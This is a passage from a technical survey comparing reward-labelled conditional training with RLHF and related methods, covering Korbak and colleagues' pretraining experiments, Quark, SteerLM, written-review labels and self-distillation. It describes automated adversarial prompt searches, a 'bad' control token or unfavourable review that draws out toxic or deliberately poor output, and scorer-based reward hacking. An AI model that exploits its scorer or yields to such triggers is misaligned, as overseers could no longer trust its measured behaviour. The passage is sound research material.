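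Advantage-weighted regression adds an output to the model that estimates the segment's reward at each token. The weight becomes exp((R − V)/β), where R is the segment's actual reward and V is the estimate, so a segment gets more weight when its reward exceeds the estimate.

The paper calls the two weighted methods offline reinforcement learning. Neither method has the model generate text during training and learn from that text's score, as RLHF does, so their results are poor evidence of how RLHF would have performed.

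### Three tasks

All the models used the smallest GPT-2 architecture, with 124 million parameters. They trained on 3.32 billion tokens, about the best amount for that size according to the scaling laws of the time. The team tuned the learning rate and batch size separately for each method and task.

| Task | Training data | Scorer | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a public text collection | Detoxify, a classifier trained on rated comments | Probability that the text is toxic |
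| Personal information | 1.95 million documents from the Pile | Scrubadub, which combines search patterns with a recognizer of names | Items found per character |
| Python style | 1.5 million Python files from GitHub | pycodestyle, an automatic checker | Violations of the PEP 8 style guide per character |

The main test was to generate 4,096 samples of up to 128 tokens from each model, without a prompt, and average their scores. Lower scores are better on all three tasks.

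To measure general ability, the team estimated the KL divergence of each model from GPT-3 on text GPT-3 had written. For code, they used Codex, a 12-billion-parameter model trained on programs, instead of GPT-3. A model that assigns very low probability to GPT-3's text has probably lost some ability. But this measure favours models trained in the same way as GPT-3, and a model that has learned to avoid insults will differ from GPT-3 even if it has lost nothing useful, so the team also ran ordinary benchmarks.

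### Scores and benchmarks

The average toxicity score was 0.0141 with standard training and 0.0011, about a thirteenth of that, with conditional training. The worst samples were also less toxic. The score under conditional training was still falling when the data ran out, and Korbak and colleagues expected more data to lower it further.

Even so, 0.0011 is about twice the cut-off for a "good" sentence. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the classifier scored each generated sample as a whole but scored training text one sentence at a time. The gap may still mean that the model had not fully learned the distribution it was supposed to imitate, or that the effect of the single label wore off after the first sentence.

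Conditional training was the only method that no other method beat on both score and KL divergence in any of the three tasks. Filtering came closest on score and did better than conditional training on Python style, but it had the largest KL divergence of all the methods on personal information and Python style. Unlikelihood training greatly reduced toxicity but did little for the other two tasks. The weighted methods improved the scores only slightly and moved the models much further from GPT-3. The narrow range of weights may explain why reward weighting had so little effect on toxicity.

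The team then fine-tuned the models from the toxicity and personal information experiments on eight tasks from GLUE, a set of language understanding tests. The table shows average scores, where higher is better.

| Pretraining method | Toxicity models | Personal information models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
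| Advantage-weighted | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted | 58.2 | 70.1 |

A network with no pretraining averaged 53.4, so the reward-weighted toxicity model had lost most of the benefit of pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-2 of the same size reached 76.0. Conditional training lowered these scores little, if at all. Most of the differences in the second column are too small to rank the methods, because results varied by up to about two points between repeated fine-tuning runs.

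Conditional training also slightly beat standard training on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. But learning to write tidy code somewhat reduced the model's ability to write working code. On HumanEval, in which a model writes short programs that have to pass automatic tests, the conditional model did worse than the standard one, and filtering and both weighted methods did at least as well as the conditional model. Only filtering matched standard training, and only when the models had 100 attempts at each problem.

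Samples from conditional training used a less varied vocabulary than those from standard training, but they were not noticeably repetitive. Some loss of variety is unavoidable when a model imitates only part of its data. The result supports the forum post's claim that conditional training does not usually cause mode collapse, at least for models of this size.

### Ten rounds of adversarial prompts

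The tests without prompts measure what a model writes when nobody is trying to elicit bad text. To simulate an attacker, the team gave InstructGPT a few prompts that had already drawn bad text from the target model and asked it for 20 more. They measured how bad the target's responses to each new prompt were, added the new prompts to a pool, and favoured those that drew the worst responses when choosing examples for the next round. The team ran ten searches of ten rounds each for every model and task.

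On toxicity and personal information, the conditional model's responses after ten rounds scored up to ten times better than the standard model's, and much better than the standard model's after a single round. Filtering was about as robust as conditional training. Unlikelihood training was by far the most robust method on toxicity but the least robust on personal information.

Models that were robust on average were not robust to every prompt. The paper lists the most successful prompts from the searches, with the average score of the responses.

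| Task | Standard training | Conditional training |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Personal information | 0.036 | 0.058 |
| Python style | 0.41 | 0.71 |

On two of the three tasks, the worst prompt printed for the conditional model led to a worse score than the worst one printed for the standard model. The Python scores include the prompt, so a badly formatted prompt inflates them, but the scores for personal information exclude it. The prompt that worked on the personal information task was a list of five made-up email addresses. Its score of 0.058 means about one piece of personal information every 17 characters, which is roughly what the model would produce by continuing the list.

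One would expect a predictor to behave this way. The model received a "good" token and then a list of addresses, a combination that rarely occurs in the training data because the scorer would have labelled such a line "bad". The token and the list are conflicting evidence about what comes next, and the list is more specific. A strong enough prompt can reverse the label's effect on the model's predictions.

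The average scores were still rising for every method after ten rounds. Korbak and colleagues concluded that their models were significantly more robust than standard ones but not safe in every situation.

### The "bad" token

A model trained this way also learns the unwanted text, under a different label. A reader of the forum post asked what happened when the team used the "bad" token. Korbak replied that the models tended to produce toxic text, but not always, because 95% of the sentences were labeled "bad".

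With that threshold, "bad" means "not among the cleanest 5% of sentences". If that 5% contributes almost nothing to the average toxicity of the web, the remaining 95% are only about 5% more toxic than the web as a whole. A perfect predictor given the "bad" token would therefore behave much like an ordinary base model. If "bad" covered only the most offensive sentences, the model would be much more toxic when given that token.

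Either way, anyone who can insert the token can undo most of the benefit. One commenter suggested deleting the "bad" token from the model before release, so that an attacker would have to rediscover the representation the model had learned for it. Korbak added that one could block the corresponding direction in the model's internal activity, and guessed that subtracting the token's representation might sometimes work. Neither proposal came with a test, and both would leave the rest of what the model had learned about unwanted text in its parameters, where a suitable prompt or some fine-tuning could probably still reach it.

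The same commenters asked whether the model was more capable under one token than the other, which Korbak said the team had not studied systematically. The question matters when 95% of the data has the "bad" label, since that share must include most of the expert writing. If asking for "bad" text produced better answers, users would have a reason to do it.

### What the scorer could not measure

Automated scorers, not people, rated the text in these experiments. Detoxify was trained on people's ratings of online comments, and the other two scorers relied wholly or partly on fixed rules. All three detect features visible in a sentence or a line. Whether an answer is true or helpful usually depends on the question and on facts outside the text, so the results don't show that labels for those qualities would work as well.

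The team also used the same scorers to label the training data and to test the finished models. Suppose one web sentence in 10,000 is a veiled insult that Detoxify scores as perfectly clean. All of these insults would get the "good" label and make up one in 500 of the good sentences. A model that imitated the good sentences would produce such insults 20 times as often as an ordinary model, yet its measured toxicity would still fall. A second classifier or a panel of human raters could have detected this.

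The omission matters for the argument that conditional training exploits a reward model's mistakes less than RLHF does. The invented example partly fits that argument because the damage is limited, whereas a model trained only to maximize the score could end up writing only veiled insults. But an experiment that measures success with the scorer used in training can't show how much any method exploited that scorer's mistakes.

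The models were also very small, even for 2023; GPT-3 had about 1,400 times as many parameters. When a commenter asked whether the results would change for models with billions of parameters, Korbak was unsure, but he considered the steady improvement with more data weak evidence that larger models would benefit too. The paper cited one much larger example, Google's PaLM 2, which had control tokens on a fraction of its pretraining data.

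### Feedback from the start or only at the end

To test whether it matters when a model starts training with the scores, the team took standard models that had completed 50% or 90% of their training and used the scores for the remaining data. They tried all five methods, keeping the data in the same order and restarting the learning-rate schedule.

On personal information, conditional training from the start reached a score of 0.0013. Using it only for the last 50% of training gave 0.0018, and only for the last 10% gave 0.0023. (The paper gives the last 10% as 3.3 billion tokens, apparently a slip for the 330 million in the forum post.) By these figures, late feedback left 1.4 to 1.8 times as much personal information in the samples, slightly less than the "two to three times" in the paper's text.

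The gap was also clear on toxicity, but smaller on Python style. The models with early feedback also resisted attack better. On personal information, an attacker needed ten rounds to push the fully conditional model to the level that the late-feedback model reached after one. Even the shortest period of feedback was long by the standards of the time, when developers typically used less than 2% of the training budget for fine-tuning.

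Korbak, Bowman and Perez explained the gap with the fresh start hypothesis, that "it is easier to learn desirable behavior than to forget undesirable behavior". They said they had no strong evidence for it. Other researchers had found that language models retain much of their training data while learning new tasks, and that larger models retain more. If so, undesirable behavior learned in pretraining would become harder to remove as models grew. But those researchers were not trying to make the models forget anything, and Korbak, Bowman and Perez did not know whether the findings would hold for training meant to do so.

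The comparison is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it looks, because the model with feedback from the start was trained on ten times as many scored tokens as the one with feedback in the last 10%. The difference between them could come from the amount of feedback rather than its timing, and the paper concludes that alignment is closely tied to the quantity of feedback.

The late models also had to learn two new control tokens. Korbak and colleagues report that adding these made the models noticeably worse for about the first 100 million tokens, nearly a third of the shorter training period. A developer could avoid this by reserving the control tokens in advance.

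Forgetting may also be easier than the hypothesis assumes. In the later experiments with Llama and Qwen models described above, supervised fine-tuning on a new task often caused large drops in accuracy on old ones. These results may not extend to bad habits, though, because a model can get worse at arithmetic without becoming less likely to insult people.

The phrase "fresh start" is slightly misleading for conditional training, because the model still learns the undesirable behaviour. It learns from the beginning to associate that behaviour with its own label, so nobody has to separate it from the desirable behaviour later.

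Later experiments with larger models have produced mixed evidence. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found that tag-based steering worked best when the tags were present from the start, which fits the hypothesis. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents describing well-behaved AI systems, and got most of the benefit by adding the documents only in the last 1% of base training.

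### The missing comparison with RLHF

The late-feedback models used supervised methods, and the paper contains no RLHF results. According to a footnote, the team tried fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and a KL penalty but left those experiments out because the results were not competitive with supervised fine-tuning. The forum post gives a different reason, that focusing on supervised fine-tuning allowed a more "apples-to-apples" comparison.

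The two explanations are compatible. It is easier to attribute a difference to the timing of the feedback when every model trains on the same text with a similar loss. But someone who read only the forum post might think the team had never tried RLHF, while someone who read only the footnote might think RLHF had done worse in a fair comparison.

The footnote is weak evidence against RLHF because it omits the scores and how long the team spent tuning the reinforcement learning runs. PPO is sensitive to its settings, and OpenAI had already used it successfully on much larger models. Reinforcement learning may work badly on a 124-million-parameter model with these rewards, or a few more weeks of tuning might have improved the results.

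In the abstract of the thesis, Korbak makes a more cautious claim than the paper's title might suggest, that feedback throughout training usually works better than feedback confined to supervised fine-tuning. Korbak also compares alignment methods to the layers of a cake, with pretraining on feedback at the bottom and supervised fine-tuning, prompting and RLHF above it. On that view, conditional training would give RLHF a better model to start from. The team did not test this either, since they did not apply RLHF to any of their conditionally trained models.

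## 2022–2026: Reward-labelled fine-tuning compared with reinforcement learning

Korbak and colleagues left their reinforcement learning results out of the paper, but other teams applied reward labels to pretrained models and compared the results with PPO or GRPO. Some of these teams labelled a fixed dataset once. Others had the model write new answers, labelled those and trained it again, as with the online decision transformer. In mathematics, almost all of the improvement came from these extra rounds. The studies from 2022 to 2024 used models far weaker than those of 2026, so they are useful mainly for showing how the methods ranked.

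### Quark

In *Quark*, Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) tried to make GPT-2 large (774 million parameters) write less toxic text. The model continues a set of prompts, and a scorer rates its continuations. A program sorts every continuation collected so far by score and divides the list into five equal groups, each with its own token. The model then trains to predict each continuation given its group's token. For the next batch, the program puts the best group's token before every prompt. It then sorts the old and new continuations together, so the score needed to earn that token rises as the model improves.

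One round resembles a quantilizer that keeps the top fifth, but repeated rounds compound, as in Marks's example of the cheating agent. The loss includes a KL penalty:

$$\text{loss} = -\log P_\theta(y \mid x, k) + \beta \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_0(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, P_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}, k)\big)$$

Here k is the group's token and P₀ is the original model. The penalty is a forward KL, whereas RLHF uses the reverse.

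Training used 85,000 prompts from a collection designed to draw out toxic text, with Google's Perspective toxicity scorer as the reward. For comparison, the team wrote its own version of PPO with a KL penalty. It didn't repeat the runs often enough to give error bars. In the table, the second column gives the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic, and the third gives the same chance for prompts from a story-writing dataset not used in training. The last column gives the perplexity, under a larger GPT-2, of continuations of prompts from the first collection, where lower means more fluent.

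| Model | Toxic text, original prompts | Toxic text, story prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.520 | 0.610 | 11.3 |
| PPO | 0.044 | 0.048 | 14.3 |
| Quark | 0.035 | 0.018 | 12.5 |

Perspective also scored the finished models, so the human ratings are a useful check. On the original kind of prompt, raters found Quark's text less toxic than PPO's in 12% of comparisons and more toxic in another 12%. On story prompts, they found it less toxic in 15% and more toxic in 8%. They favoured Quark more clearly on fluency, by 28% to 18% on the original kind of prompt and 32% to 20% on story prompts.

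Quark also did slightly better than PPO at changing sentiment. Given negative openings, it wrote positive continuations 46.6% of the time, compared with 43.1% for PPO and 18.9% for CTRL, whose control codes stay fixed after training.

Lu and colleagues also tried training only on the highest-reward group of text. The chance of toxic text fell further, to 0.014, but perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9 and a measure of variety in word pairs dropped from 0.79 to 0.43. They suspected that the model had overfitted to the best examples. Training on all five groups gave a slightly lower reward but kept the text fluent and varied.

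### Chain of Hindsight

*Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023) trains a model on sequences that each contain a question, then a poor answer marked as bad, then a better answer marked as good. The model learns to write the better answer with the worse one in its context. At run time it receives only the question and the word "Good".

The loss covers the answers but not the feedback text. Paired answers are often nearly identical, so a model could do well by copying the first into the second. To discourage this, the method randomly masks up to 5% of the earlier tokens during training. The method is offline because it trains on existing human comparisons of answers, summaries and dialogues.

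The Chain of Hindsight experiments mainly used GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, and OPT. The researchers reported tuning PPO and its reward model for the best possible results, and they also tuned the other methods. Seventy-five hired raters then compared Chain of Hindsight with each alternative, and some comparisons were ties.

| Alternative | Summaries: alternative preferred | Summaries: Chain of Hindsight preferred | Dialogue: alternative preferred | Dialogue: Chain of Hindsight preferred |
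|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on preferred answers | 28.2% | 44.0% | 19.1% | 39.4% |
| One label per answer | 29.6% | 42.3% | 22.1% | 36.8% |
| RLHF with PPO | 30.8% | 45.3% | 23.4% | 36.9% |

The second row shows ordinary conditional training. Raters never compared it directly with RLHF, but they preferred Chain of Hindsight to both by similar margins. On summaries, the margin was 12.7 points over conditional training and 14.5 over RLHF; on dialogue, it was 14.7 and 13.5. RLHF scored slightly higher than conditional training on an automatic measure of overlap with reference summaries.

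Comparing the first and third rows makes these results less impressive for offline labelling. On summaries, RLHF lost by almost as much as simple fine-tuning on the preferred answers, which lost by 15.8 points. PPO had apparently gained very little from its reward model, even after tuning, so matching it was not a demanding test.

Chain of Hindsight's results also depended on model size and data. It did slightly worse than simpler fine-tuning on small models and outperformed it only as models grew. A model trained with Chain of Hindsight on public preference data did about as well as Koala, which was fine-tuned without labels on conversations with ChatGPT. Ordinary conditional training on the same public data did considerably worse than Koala.

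### SteerLM and OpenChat

*SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) replaced the single label with several numbers. A model trained on human ratings scores existing answers for attributes such as quality, helpfulness and humour, and a second model learns to predict the answers given those scores. Dong and colleagues presented this as an alternative to RLHF that is simpler and lets users choose the attributes at run time.

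The first published comparison was weak because its two models differed in size and pretraining as well as in method. NVIDIA, which developed SteerLM, reported that a 43-billion-parameter SteerLM model scored 655.75 points on the Vicuna automatic evaluation, against 612.75 for a 30-billion-parameter RLHF version of LLaMA. *HelpSteer* (2023) later applied SteerLM to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, using a 13-billion-parameter model to assign the labels.

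*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports a fairer comparison, the largest described here, in which every method used Llama 3 70B and the same reward model. At least three people rated each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. This avoids the problem of turning comparisons into labels, because a 4 means about the same thing for every question. At run time, the team asked for 4 on the first three attributes and 2 on complexity and verbosity, which gave better answers than asking for 4 on everything.

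They tried five learning rates and five KL penalty strengths for PPO. They also tested direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers. In the table, TruthfulQA tests whether a model can recognize true answers, and the other three benchmarks score the quality of its responses. GPT-4 Turbo judged the MT-Bench responses.

| Method | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
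|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning without labels | 7.96 | 60.3 | 32.9 | 39.6 |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 59.2 | 31.1 | 39.3 |
| SteerLM 2.0, two rounds | 8.28 | 59.1 | 29.9 | 39.1 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 56.3 | 33.2 | 39.9 |
| DPO, with a second stage on the model's own answers | 8.09 | 63.3 | 29.2 | 42.5 |

SteerLM scored highest on MT-Bench, which the team also used to choose checkpoints. On the other three benchmarks it scored no higher than fine-tuning without labels. PPO did badly on TruthfulQA, possibly because its training prompts contained few multiple-choice questions, and made little difference on the other benchmarks. The Arena Hard scores have a margin of error of more than two points, so most of the differences there could be due to chance. At this scale, labelling and PPO performed about equally well, and neither was much better than ordinary fine-tuning on good data.

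SteerLM 2.0 adds practice. The SteerLM model writes ten answers to each of 20,000 prompts, and the reward model estimates how well each answer fits the requested attributes. By Bayes' rule, this fixes how probable each answer ought to be. Training then changes the log-probability of answer i in proportion to

$$w_i - b_i$$

where w is the share of the group's probability that the answer should have and b is the share it has now, both adjusted for how the answers were sampled. At the start, b is 0.1 for each of ten answers. One that ought to have a share of 0.25 gets a weight of +0.15, and one that ought to have 0.02 gets −0.08. As in GRPO, the weights in a group sum to zero and some answers become less likely. Unlike pure reward maximization, the training stops when the shares match, before the best answer takes all the probability.

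*OpenChat* (2023) labelled each conversation by its source and gave each source a coarse reward and a distinct prompt token. The method, which the paper calls conditioned reinforcement learning fine-tuning, keeps the policy close to a reference model that also receives the source label. Labelling by source requires no raters, but it can't separate a good answer from a bad one in the same source.

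*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) tested its own version of SteerLM, which drifted far from the starting model and reached a very high perplexity. The paper's preferred method, which used written feedback from GPT-3.5 as the label, had a perplexity close to DPO's. The paper's version of SteerLM differed from the original in several ways, so the drift may not be typical of SteerLM.

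### Written reviews as labels

*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* extended the use of written feedback with the feedback-conditional policy, a model conditioned on a whole review. The paper uses words instead of scores because the same number can hide very different faults. An answer that is "redundant but correct" and one that is "compact but has many typos" might both score 0.8. A model that reads the reviews could in principle learn correctness from the first answer and brevity from the second, then combine them when asked for both.

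In the first stage, which is offline, the team started from Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model. The main experiment used Big-Math, a collection of 251,000 mathematics problems. The model generated eight answers to each problem. The team picked one right and one wrong answer, and GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, reviewed and scored both. The team then trained Qwen to predict each answer with its review placed before the question, using ordinary cross-entropy loss with good and bad answers weighted equally.

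In the second stage, the program draws a favourable review from the first stage and places it before a new question, and the model writes answers to match that review. GPT-5-nano then reviews the answers, and the model trains on each one with its new review in place of the original. For example, if the original review was "correct and clear" but GPT-5-nano finds the answer muddled, the model trains on it as an example of a muddled answer.

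The paper describes the method as needing no verifiers, scalar scores or data filtering, but the experiment used some of each. The team discarded problems on which all eight answers were right or all were wrong, which required checking the answers. They also used GPT-5-nano's scores to decide which reviews were favourable.

The main baseline was GRPO, which scores each answer against the average for the same question, and another was fine-tuning on correct answers only. The table shows average accuracy in percent on five mathematics and three general reasoning benchmarks, with a separate training run for each subject.

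| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| Correct answers only | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| Reviews as labels, offline | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| GRPO from the base model | 38.4 | 43.9 |
| Correct answers only, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Reviews as labels, then practice | 38.7 | 47.8 |

Offline, reviews were slightly less useful than discarding the wrong answers. After practice, the feedback-conditional policy matched the best GRPO result in both subjects. Its 0.3-point lead in mathematics is an average over five benchmarks, and GRPO was ahead on two of them. The lead also depended on the training schedule. Four updates for each batch of new answers gave 38.7, while a single update on a smaller batch gave 35.3.

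GRPO learned from GPT-5-nano's scores in this experiment, so both methods had the same source of feedback. This makes it a fair comparison of how they use an imperfect judge. But developers training on mathematics can usually check the final answer automatically, and the result doesn't show that reviews would match GRPO trained with a reliable check.

### Lower scores, shorter answers and bad work on request

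Scores from GPT-5-nano rose quickly for both methods at first, then went higher for GRPO than for the feedback-conditional policy. Accuracy in mathematics was about the same, so the extra score did not correspond to more correct answers. The paper concludes that its method avoids the reward hacking common with scalar rewards. The result fits the argument that conditioning exploits a scorer less, and unlike the toxicity experiments of 2023, it includes a measure of success independent of the scorer. However, GRPO was no less accurate, so its higher scores might reflect clearer writing that deserved them.

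Practice also introduced a way for the method to fail. When the requested reviews praised concise answers, the average answer became shorter over training and the loss became unstable. Short answers received reviews calling them concise, and training on those pairs made the next answers even shorter. Repeated training on the model's own labelled answers pushed one property too far, even though no reward model was being maximized. The team fixed this by removing reviews that mentioned length, after which answers grew steadily longer, as they do under GRPO.

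The feedback-conditional policy's accuracy rose or fell with the review placed before the problem. On MATH500, a set of competition-style problems, the base model answered 63.8% correctly. The feedback-conditional policy scored 68.5% after a fully favourable review and 17.1% after a fully unfavourable one, which described the work as incoherent and incomplete. When the review mentioned superfluous code, 74.3% of answers contained code, compared with 22.7% under the favourable review. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the developer's own fine-tuned version, scored between 76% and 78% regardless of the review.

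The paper uses the low score to show that learning from bad answers didn't prevent good ones. But as with the "bad" token of 2023, anyone who controls the label could use it to make the model answer badly. An unfavourable review lowered the score by 47 points, while a favourable one raised it by only 5. If only correct answers received favourable reviews, a perfectly conditioned model would answer correctly whenever the base model had any chance of doing so. In practice, a wrong answer is much easier to produce than a correct one, because the model has to generate correct reasoning token by token and a favourable review does not supply the missing steps.

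### Fixed labels and practice

For three of these methods, the effect of training on fixed, labelled data can be roughly separated from the added effect of training on new text the model generates as it learns. For Quark, the fixed-data result comes from an experiment in which the original model generated all the training text.

| Measure | Change from fixed labels | Further change from practice |
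|---|---|---|
| Quark, chance of toxic text in 25 attempts | −0.34 | −0.15 |
| SteerLM, MT-Bench points | +0.21 | +0.11 |
| Feedback-conditional policy, general reasoning | +4.8 | +4.3 |
| Feedback-conditional policy, mathematics | +1.8 | +9.9 |

The comparison is inexact because the first row mixes two sets of prompts, and SteerLM's fixed data came mostly from stronger models rather than from the model in training. Even so, fixed labels produced about two thirds of the improvement in the first two rows and only 15% in mathematics. Toxicity depends largely on wording, and a model that can predict both rude and polite text already has the ability to write either. Solving mathematics problems correctly takes a long series of steps, and the first stage contains few new examples of correct solutions to hard problems.

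Fixed labels also helped more when the data were uneven in quality. In the SteerLM experiments, labelling the crowd-written Open Assistant dataset raised the MT-Bench score from 6.75 to 7.44 and the Arena Hard score from 9.8 to 19.2. On a newer dataset written mostly by strong models, where most answers were already good, labelling raised the MT-Bench score by only 0.21.

Training Quark on newly generated text reduced toxicity substantially only when the model generated that text with the best group's token. Lu and colleagues also tried a version that used a random group's token. The average toxicity of its worst continuation was 0.286, hardly better than the 0.291 from training on the original model's text, compared with 0.194 when Quark used the best token. Generating text with the best token and then training on it can also fairly be described as reinforcement learning.

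### How close practice comes to reinforcement learning

In its discussion of the second stage, *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* remarks that cross-entropy on a model's own samples is a policy gradient with every advantage set to one. A policy gradient is the basic update in reinforcement learning. For an answer y, it moves the parameters in the direction

$$A(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y \mid x)$$

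where ∇ log P is the change that makes the answer more likely and the advantage A says how much better the answer was than expected. A negative advantage makes it less likely. Cross-entropy training has the same formula with A = 1 for every answer.

Without labels, training a model on answers sampled from its own distribution would have no effect on average, because the many small updates toward common answers and the few large updates toward rare ones cancel exactly. In the feedback-conditional policy, the new reviews determine which answers become more likely.

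A simplified version with two labels shows this. Suppose the model is asked for "good" answers and writes four, of which one is labelled "good" and three "bad". Training makes the first answer more likely after "good" and the other three more likely after "bad". For the "good" label, the four answers therefore have weights of 1, 0, 0 and 0. Giving every answer the same weight would produce no update on average, so subtracting the group's mean of 0.25 from each weight changes the size of the expected update but not its direction. The resulting weights of 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25 are the advantages that a simple form of GRPO would assign if "good" earned a reward of 1 and "bad" earned 0.

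In this simplified version, the first update after each batch is reinforcement learning on a reward of 0 or 1. In the real method, reviews vary in wording, so a new review seldom matches the requested one exactly, and the model has to generalize between them. The model also learns from failed answers what other reviews mean, which is why it can write bad work on request. The paper adds that unit advantages favour some answers according to length, and that averaging the loss over tokens in a different way improved results by 0.7 points.

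This weakens the contrast that the safety argument relies on. Hubinger and colleagues had already drawn the same parallel, and Lu and colleagues call Quark a reinforcement learning algorithm. A model trained once on labelled text from elsewhere is only predicting that text, but once it trains on its own attempts at a "good" label, training also pushes it towards whatever receives that label, including outputs labelled "good" by mistake. The feedback-conditional policy's results support using the method to learn from written feedback, but they are weak evidence that a pure predictor can match reinforcement learning.

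Labels can also be used in reinforcement learning. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave a model a number α and trained it with a policy gradient to raise the average reward of the worst fraction α of its answers. A user can then ask for more caution by lowering α. In tests with up to 8 billion parameters, one such model performed about as well as separate models trained for each level of risk. The label here selects the training objective instead of describing the training text.

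### Self-distillation from feedback

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) used conditioning to produce the training signal instead of to control the finished model. The model first answers a question without help. A program collects feedback, such as an error message from running the answer's code, and shows the model the question again with this feedback included. The model then computes how probable each token of its first answer is given the feedback, without writing a second answer. Training moves the model's unaided predictions towards these better-informed ones, so the model with feedback serves as the teacher for the same model without it.

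For a question x, feedback f and an attempt y, the basic loss is

$$\text{loss} = \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, P_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big)$$

with the teacher's side held fixed during each update. Hübotter and colleagues show that this too is a policy gradient. The advantage of a possible next token v is

$$A_t(v) = \log \frac{P_\theta(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{P_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

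If a token's probability falls from 0.8 to 0.2 when the model is given the feedback, the token's advantage is about −1.39. If the feedback doesn't change the probability, the advantage is zero. In one example, the model writes a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is that n should not be included. The feedback mainly lowers the probability of the part of the code that makes the range run up to n. GRPO would give every token in the answer the same advantage, including the correct ones.

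The team compared the method with an improved version of GRPO, tuning the settings of both. In the first set of tests, the environment's only feedback was whether an answer was right, so the method used a successful attempt at the same question as feedback for the failed ones. Across four science subjects and a tool-use task, with Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B-Instruct, self-distillation scored 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. More than two thirds of that lead came from Olmo's chemistry results, where self-distillation scored 80.0% and GRPO 56.7%. GRPO scored higher in biology with both models.

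The second test, on the competitive programming problems in LiveCodeBench v6, gave the model more detailed feedback, including error messages and failed test cases. Self-distillation with Qwen3-8B reached 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. It added little time per step because scoring an existing answer again is much faster than generating a new one.

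It can also learn before it has solved a problem. GRPO gets no training signal while every attempt fails, because all the scores equal their average. On very hard programming problems, which the original model solved less than 3% of the time even with 64 attempts, training on the error messages from each attempt needed a third as many attempts as repeated sampling to find solutions.

These methods rely on the model interpreting feedback correctly. In their survey, *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) warn that models trained on critiques may learn to follow even incorrect critiques, and that no theory yet establishes when written feedback improves a policy. Error messages from a program are fairly unlikely to be wrong. Hübotter and colleagues found that the advantage over GRPO grew with model size, which they attribute to larger models being better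 at using information in the prompt.

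## 2023–2026: What frontier developers used instead, and why

When Korbak and colleagues published their pretraining experiments in 2023, leading developers were already using RLHF for their chat models, and almost all of them kept building on reinforcement learning. Google was the clearest exception. It put control tokens into the pretraining data of a frontier model that year and still listed a form of conditional training among its methods in 2025.

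### Google's control tokens

Google added control tokens for toxicity to a small fraction of the pretraining text for PaLM 2, a model it used in its chatbot Bard. The tokens were based on scores from Perspective, which the Quark experiments also used. At run time, the low-toxicity token made PaLM 2 less likely to continue a web passage or a conversation with toxic text. Google reported no loss of other abilities.

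A prompt that presented the exchange as a conversation with a well-behaved assistant reduced toxic replies more than the tokens did. Google concluded that methods built for a particular use, such as tuning a model for dialogue, were still more effective. Outsiders can't easily repeat the test. *Dolma* (2024), which documents an open collection of pretraining text, notes that Google did not disclose its toxicity threshold or the length of the passages it scored, and gave too little detail about the tokens.

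Google's later reports mention the method only intermittently. *Gemini* (2023), on PaLM 2's successor, describes filtering high-risk text out of the training data and then reducing safety risks mostly through supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. It doesn't mention control tokens. *Gemma* (2024) and *Gemma 2* (2024), on Google's smaller open models, also describe filtering. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) lists "conditional pre-training" beside filtering, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but gives details only of the other three. According to Longport's news summary *Google Gemini 3.0 Pro model card released*, Google listed the same four methods for Gemini 3 Pro.

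So Google either kept conditional training or returned to it, and combined it with reinforcement learning, much as Korbak had recommended. It is unknown how much text Google labels, what the labels mean, or what they add to the finished model.

### NVIDIA's labels

NVIDIA tried labels in both pretraining and fine-tuning. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) trained models of 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters on up to 150 million samples of about 2,000 tokens. They put a sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post" before 90% of the cleanest samples and one with the opposite meaning before 90% of the most toxic. About 65% of the samples got no label.

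With the non-toxic sentence before the prompt, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell by 61% on average. Replacing the toxic samples with clean ones lowered it by only 17%. Accuracy on five standard benchmarks stayed about the same. The larger models had ten times as many parameters as those of Korbak and colleagues, so the benefit was not confined to very small models. It also did not require a label on every passage. However, Perspective supplied both the labels and the test scores, so this experiment, like the earlier one, could not detect Perspective's errors.

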